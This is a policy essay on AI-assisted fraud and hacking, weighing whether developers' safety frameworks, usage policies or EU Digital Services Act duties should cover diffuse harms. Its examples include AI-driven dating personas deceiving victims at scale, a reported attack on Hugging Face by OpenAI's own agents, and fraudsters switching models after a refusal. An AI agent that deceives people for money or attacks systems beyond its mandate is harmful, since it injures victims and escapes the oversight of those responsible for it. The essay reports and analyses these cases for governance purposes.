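For a campaign that large, a court would have to decide what human oversight means. The dating personas acted without oversight if a person must supervise each conversation, but not if supervising the campaign is enough, because the studio wrote their instructions, monitored users' suspicions and employed people to reassure those users. The second reading seems better, since under the first almost any automatic program would count as unsupervised. But the second would also count most of the reported hacking campaigns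 as supervised, because people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

The court would then have to count the incidents. The use of an agent strengthens the case for counting the whole campaign as one incident, because a single instruction can start thousands of frauds with no further effort from the operator. In that respect, the campaign is closer than an ordinary scam to the release of a disease. But the agent, like a human gang, still has to deceive each victim separately, and California's legislators deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the draft. Under the enacted wording, 10,000 deceptions are more likely to count as 10,000 incidents than as one.

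Some hacking campaigns fit the words "single incident" more easily. A breach at one supplier can expose all its customers, as in the case in the table with about 200 customers. Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes an FBI post about a compromise in October 2026 that led to attempted log-ins at more than 2,250 customer organisations. A court could treat the breach at the supplier as the incident and the customers' losses as its consequences, but most fraud campaigns have no such common point of failure.

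California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's own agents, according to Khaama Press. Because the case involves one victim, the court is unlikely to decide how to count victims when there are thousands.

### Automated hacking and automated fraud

Company frameworks distinguish between the two more sharply than California's law does. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can automate and scale existing attacks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. When tests in August left OpenAI unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra, it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every application in which Astra acted as an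 agent. Astra's abilities were enough to trigger these steps, although no outsider had misused the model.

Suppose two agents, working with the same degree of automation, both take $3,000 from each of 10,000 victims. One hacks into the accounts of small businesses, while the other persuades people to send it money. The ability to run the hacking campaign could place a model at OpenAI's High level, but the company has no fraud threshold that the scam could trigger.

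The closest match for automated fraud is the loss-of-control category in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which includes autonomous conduct that would be extortion or theft if a person had done it. But the levels in that category measure how well a model works independently, deceives its overseers and escapes control. The category fits poorly because an agent that runs a scam as a swindler instructed is still under the swindler's control.

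Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for criminals who use its models to hack, although most of the cases of automation it has published involve hackers. The company applies cyber safeguards outside that threshold system. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and says that the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may explain the lack of malicious activity, but so may limited access, since Mythos was not available to the general public.

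There are practical reasons to treat hacking and fraud differently. Hacking is easier to test for and could cause a single disaster, while fraud relies on skills that are also useful for honest work. The dating personas' instructions, for example, resembled those of a legitimate companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments.

Developers can test how well an agent automates a scam, as well as how well it holds a friendly conversation. A developer could have an agent pursue hundreds of simulated victims for a week and measure how many it kept talking to, whether it asked for money and how often a person had to step in. This would show whether a new model could replace much more of a scam operation's staff than the last one, though it would not predict total losses.

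### One operator and one account

Agents can also make a campaign easier to stop. Four hundred swindlers with separate accounts require 400 investigations, and one swindler's conversations may reveal nothing about the others. An agent-run campaign may have a single operator, whose account contains the instructions, the list of targets and a record of what happened to them. Anthropic linked the 70 fake news sites to one operator account. Google found much of the evidence about exploit_agent on a single exposed server, and its analysts say current attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed.

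Many operators, however, do not rely on one account. The dating studio got access through resellers, opened accounts for many throwaway organisations and used models from several companies for different jobs. The hacktivist worked for a month with stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. CyberCartel reportedly switched to another model when one refused a request. Exploit_agent used commercial models as well as models running locally, outside any developer's control.

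How quickly a campaign is detected also matters. The dating network reached about 1,800 people a day on average, so finding it a week later could have exposed about 12,500 more if it kept reaching new people at that rate. Some of the hacking groups stole data within hours of breaking in, so banning their accounts afterwards could prevent further attacks but not recover the data.

Having one operator to pursue therefore helps the police, but it limits the damage only if someone finds the campaign early. Early detection should be easier for a scam that takes weeks to reach its first large payment than for a break-in that takes hours. Investigators had less time with the dating network, because its users were already paying for messages during the deception.

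## Should aggregate harm be part of safety frameworks?

Even if AI-assisted fraud costs several billion dollars a year and covert campaigns slowly wear down trust in elections, it would be unclear whether developers should deal with these harms through their safety frameworks. They could instead spend more on enforcing their usage policies, or legislators could regulate that enforcement directly.

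### The case for usage policies

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand, and the same reasoning applies to fraud. Once a model is public, its developer can see which scams people attempt, block them and watch how the offenders adapt. The developer can fix a filter a month after it misses a new kind of scam, but a fix may come too late if a model has helped someone release a dangerous pathogen.

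That is a strong reason to monitor, but a company that can correct a harm might not do so. The European Commission alleges that Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk on Facebook and Instagram, yet the risk stayed largely unchanged over four annual assessments, as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission*.

Tests before release are also a poor guide to total losses from fraud, which depend on how many fraudsters use the model and how many payments banks block. With a biological weapon, one capable user may be enough to cause a disaster, so the model's ability is a much better guide to the danger. This is a good argument against basing a fraud threshold on a test score, but a weaker one against covering fraud in a framework at all, because OpenAI's risk assessments already draw on outside research, market analyses and experience with released models. Evidence of how fraudsters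 used the previous model may be the best available guide to how they will use a new one.

Other institutions also help prevent these harms. A bank can delay a payment and a social network can remove a fake profile, while the developer may see only a friendly message. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly criticised OpenAI for dropping persuasion from its framework in 2025, accepts that many persuasion risks need a response from society. He would leave risks at OpenAI's old medium level, which included typical scams, to other teams at the company and to society at large. But each institution can wait for the others to act, so the developer's responsibilities still need to be clear.

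A longer list of risks could also distract from the worst ones. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a board that receives many reports about spam may read the one about a pathogen less carefully. Anthropic shortened its own list in February 2026, removing radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest the company may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

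A developer could limit the distraction by giving diffuse misuse its own staff and a lower tier. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity already covers growth in ordinary attacks, and the company still identified Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

### The case for frameworks

A safety framework ties a developer's release decision to what it knows about a risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that judgement. If OpenAI applied this requirement properly to fraud, its staff would have to explain before release why they expected the safeguards to work and what evidence would change their minds, an explanation the usage policies do not require.

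Frameworks also bring risks to senior people's attention. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must approve the report if the company's decision to proceed rests partly on how little risk it adds to what other developers already cause. Each year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. A rise in romance scams triggers none of this if the framework does not cover fraud.

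However, these commitments are weaker than they may appear. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They conclude that without more outside review it will "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic has since expanded outside review, but it no longer promises to pause if it cannot keep risks acceptably low. Adding fraud to such a framework would make the company explain its decisions about fraud, but might not change them.

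Customers and regulators who rely on a usage policy cannot count on its rules staying in place. But safety frameworks change too, as when OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers.

Another argument for broad frameworks comes from Mowshowitz, who thinks it is a mistake to defend only against dangers a developer can describe in detail. He objects to OpenAI no longer listing "unknown unknowns" as a risk. He is mainly concerned with very capable models, but his point also applies to diffuse misuse. A threat model for scams might miss a new kind of fraud that a measure of total losses could reveal.

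Usage policies also don't require anyone to estimate total misuse. This gap is the best argument for a new duty, although a law could require the estimate without adding fraud to a safety framework.

The power to stop a release may be the least useful part of a framework for dealing with fraud, although it is often seen as the main advantage. Suppose a new model would lead to 40,000 extra frauds a year, each costing the victim $3,000. Delaying it for three months would prevent 10,000 frauds and save victims $30 million. But if 100 million honest users would each have gained $1 a month from the model, the delay would cost them $300 million. A filter that cost $5 million a year and stopped half the extra frauds would save victims $60 million a year. Developers should therefore have to show that their safeguards work, but they should seldom have to delay a model because of ordinary fraud.

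### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires large online companies to assess harm that builds up from many small acts. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The definition of systemic risk sets no minimum loss and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. An independent auditor checks compliance annually. The company must correct any deficiencies the auditor finds and document how it did so, as *Doing Audits Right* (2025) explains.

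Meta's advertisements are the clearest example of how these rules apply to fraud. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to promote fake investments. The Commission said that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the harm was. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission also faulted Meta's efforts to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of these advertisements, often automatically.

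The Commission considered the combined exposure of millions of people and asked whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce it. It did not need to show that any one advertisement had caused a catastrophe.

Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Like Anthropic's total of banned accounts, these figures don't show how much was missed. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide revenue of over $200 billion, or more than $12 billion.

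Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened the Meta investigation in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the law by early December 2026 but had fined only Temu, AliExpress and X, for a total of €870 million. The Commission says its decisions have to stand up in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. Three days before the announcement about Meta's scam advertisements, the Commission closed a separate case after Meta agreed to make illegal content easier to report.

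### What the audits have found

The audits have caught some weak assessments. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that the marketplace AliExpress rated the risk of fraud "very low", but its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit goods worked well enough. FTI also judged the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, which suggests that a critical audit does not always lead a company to change.

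Auditors sometimes avoid the most disputed subjects. KPMG did not assess TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators were already investigating them. Deloitte left out seven areas of risk at the retailer Shein for the same reason. The auditors say that regulators have confidential information that auditors cannot see. That is a fair reason for caution, but it leaves the public without an independent assessment of these subjects during the investigation, which may last years.

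The reports are also hard to compare from one year to the next. Meta combined its Facebook and Instagram assessments, which shortened them by 45 per cent, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing and Shein also changed their scoring. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports show only how companies perform against the risks set out in the law, not whether users are safe.

Outside researchers can find what a company's own figures obscure. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita gave Meta evidence about almost 60 fraudulent pages that bought more than 570 advertisements in early 2025. People viewed these advertisements almost a million times. Almost half ran for four hours or less to avoid detection, so a slow review process could have removed every advertisement that users reported and still failed to prevent most of the harm.

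A company can also avoid a difficult subject by defining its service narrowly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined three of X's annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, although people could use the chatbot within X. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok either as part of its service or as a related system. AI companies could similarly assess their own app but leave out access through other businesses.

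### Whether the law reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra rules, so no audit has yet tested how they work for an AI model. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for its search function alone.

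It is unclear how far the duties cover the many ChatGPT conversations that do not involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that Article 34 includes "related systems" and argue that the chat function could qualify as one. They add that OpenAI will have to assess its advertising system, since advertisers can now buy ads in ChatGPT across Europe. If fraudsters buy ads there, OpenAI will face much the same problem as Meta.

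A more basic difficulty is that the DSA was designed for services where victims encounter the harm, as when a Facebook user sees a scam advertisement on Facebook. In most AI-assisted fraud, the scammer uses the chatbot and the victim receives the message somewhere else. OpenAI could carefully assess what ChatGPT tells its users about elections and investments and still largely overlook the scams ChatGPT helps them commit against others. The Commission would have to make clear that the assessment must include both.

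Other chatbots with web search could face the same duties if they have enough users. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains that the Commission looks at what a service does, whatever its owner calls it. The article also warns that these duties do not fit neatly with those in the EU's AI Act. A company may therefore have to assess the same model twice, once for its capabilities and once for its effects as a service.

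### A yearly limit on total harm

The most direct way to count small harms together would be to set a yearly threshold for each developer, such as $1 billion in fraud losses caused by its models. Crossing it could require a board review and stronger safeguards. A regulator could estimate the total by having developers search their records for a sample of confirmed scam messages.

Suppose yearly fraud losses are $68 billion, as Gallup estimated for American adults, and a developer finds that its models wrote messages in 300 of 10,000 sampled fraud cases. If those cases were of average size, the models were involved in about $2 billion of losses. If victims would have kept only a quarter of that money without the models, the models caused about $510 million of losses, which is below the threshold. If victims would have kept three quarters, the models caused about $1.5 billion. A sample of 10,000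 is large enough to estimate the models' involvement fairly precisely, but it cannot show what the fraudsters would have done without them.

A threshold for total losses would also penalise developers for having more users. A careful developer with 500 million users, one in 10,000 of whom commits a fraud, would have 50,000 frauds, while a careless one with 20 million users and ten times the rate would have only 20,000. Developers could also reduce the count by deleting records sooner, and it would no longer include fraudsters who moved to open-weight models.

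Companies already dispute much simpler thresholds. The owner of the pornography site Stripchat told the Commission that it had about 31 million monthly users in the EU, below the DSA's threshold of 45 million. The Commission counted about 62 million. Much of the difference came from visitors who left after one page, whom the company had excluded. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU's General Court held that the Commission could reject this exclusion, even though the law prescribes no method of counting. Fraud losses caused by AI would be much harder to count than website visitors.

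A threshold that triggered a burdensome response would also discourage developers from looking for harm. Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite partly by arguing that its old thresholds gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed them. A yearly total would therefore work better as a reason for a regulator to investigate than as an automatic limit on releases.

### A middle tier for significant harm

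A framework could instead set a lower tier for models that make fraud much easier without threatening a single disaster, as Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels do for weapons and loss of control. The developer would use simulated victims to measure how much human work an AI agent saves. If the last model needed 200 hours of human help to keep 100 simulated victims talking for a week and the new one needs 20, one scammer could run ten times as many conversations with the same amount of work. Outside testers would repeat part of the experiment.

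A developer could get a reassuring result by giving the agent poor instructions or few tools. OpenAI already treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound and allows a safety margin, and the same practice would help here.

A fraud tier would also become meaningless if every new model reached it. Mowshowitz acknowledges this argument about OpenAI's old medium level, which every decent model would soon have reached and which did not prevent release, but he regrets its removal because it helped people compare models. A fraud tier would be more useful if it required a specific response, such as showing that monitoring could handle ten times as many conversations from each scammer.

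### Triggers based on observed misuse

A developer could also commit to act when misuse reaches a certain level. For instance, if confirmed scams doubled after a release, the developer might have 30 days to strengthen its safeguards and report to its board. OpenAI could include such a trigger among the conditions that would invalidate its justification for a release.

The obvious way for a developer to avoid the trigger is to look less carefully for misuse. Suppose 100 conversations in every million involve fraud and the developer finds 20 of them. If it improves detection and finds 50, its reported rate rises to two and a half times what it was. If it cuts its trust-and-safety staff and finds only five, the reported rate falls by three quarters. The actual amount of fraud is the same in both cases.

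An independent auditor could avoid this by reviewing a random sample of conversations using the same method each time. If 100 in every million conversations involved fraud, a sample of one million would contain about 100 cases, enough to detect a doubling. The auditor would need classifiers to review that many conversations, and would have to check some of the results by hand, including conversations marked harmless. The audit would also require strict privacy protections, and it could miss a scam spread across conversations that each looked innocent.

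### Required reports on misuse rates

Even without a trigger, the law could require every large developer to report how often people misuse its models. California would not have to start from nothing, since Williams and Freund note that SB 53 already requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. A separate section on diffuse misuse could give:

- the number of active accounts and conversations
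- confirmed misuse by type, such as fraud or covert political campaigns
- an estimate of undetected misuse, based on random samples
- the time between the first harmful request and the developer's response
- the number of people targeted, where the developer can establish it

The developer would collect the data, an auditor would check the samples and a regulator would set the definitions. Experience with the DSA suggests keeping those definitions the same for several years. If companies can change their scoring method every year, nobody can tell whether a risk is falling.

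Misuse rates are easy to manipulate. A company that adds 100 million harmless automated requests to its count will appear safer without stopping any scams, so companies should report totals as well. Publishing these figures could also help offenders by showing them which scams a developer rarely detects, so the regulator could receive the full data and publish a less detailed version.

Reporting alone does not require developers to improve, and a high figure might only mean that a developer reports honestly. But reporting would burden developers far less than delaying models, and it would supply evidence needed to set any later threshold.

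### Binding rules for trust and safety

Legislators could also limit safety frameworks to catastrophic risks and require trust-and-safety work separately. Large developers would have to assess fraud, influence operations and image abuse every year, employ enough staff to handle them, share information about serious cases and submit to an independent audit. A regulator could test the system with unannounced simulated scams.

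Staffing requirements could prevent the most obvious neglect. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. Companies could easily evade a minimum headcount by giving existing staff new titles, so the regulator would also need to test what the safety staff achieved.

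Targets for speed have a similar weakness, because a fast decision can still be wrong and a target based on user reports doesn't cover content that nobody reports. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, X met targets agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspect content more quickly, but Ofcom remained concerned about how the company handled illegal hate and terrorist material.

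Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more provisions when it has not vigorously enforced the ones it already has. That is a good reason for the EU to apply the DSA to ChatGPT before writing another law. The argument is weaker for the American states, whose definitions of catastrophic risk exclude most diffuse misuse.

Separate rules suit these harms better than a wider safety framework because the rules apply where developers can observe misuse and don't require anyone to classify a year of frauds as a catastrophe. They could still affect releases. If an audit found that a developer's monitoring had failed to control fraud on its current model, the developer would have to fix the problem before giving the same customers a more capable model. For an open-weight model, the equivalent check would have to happen before release.
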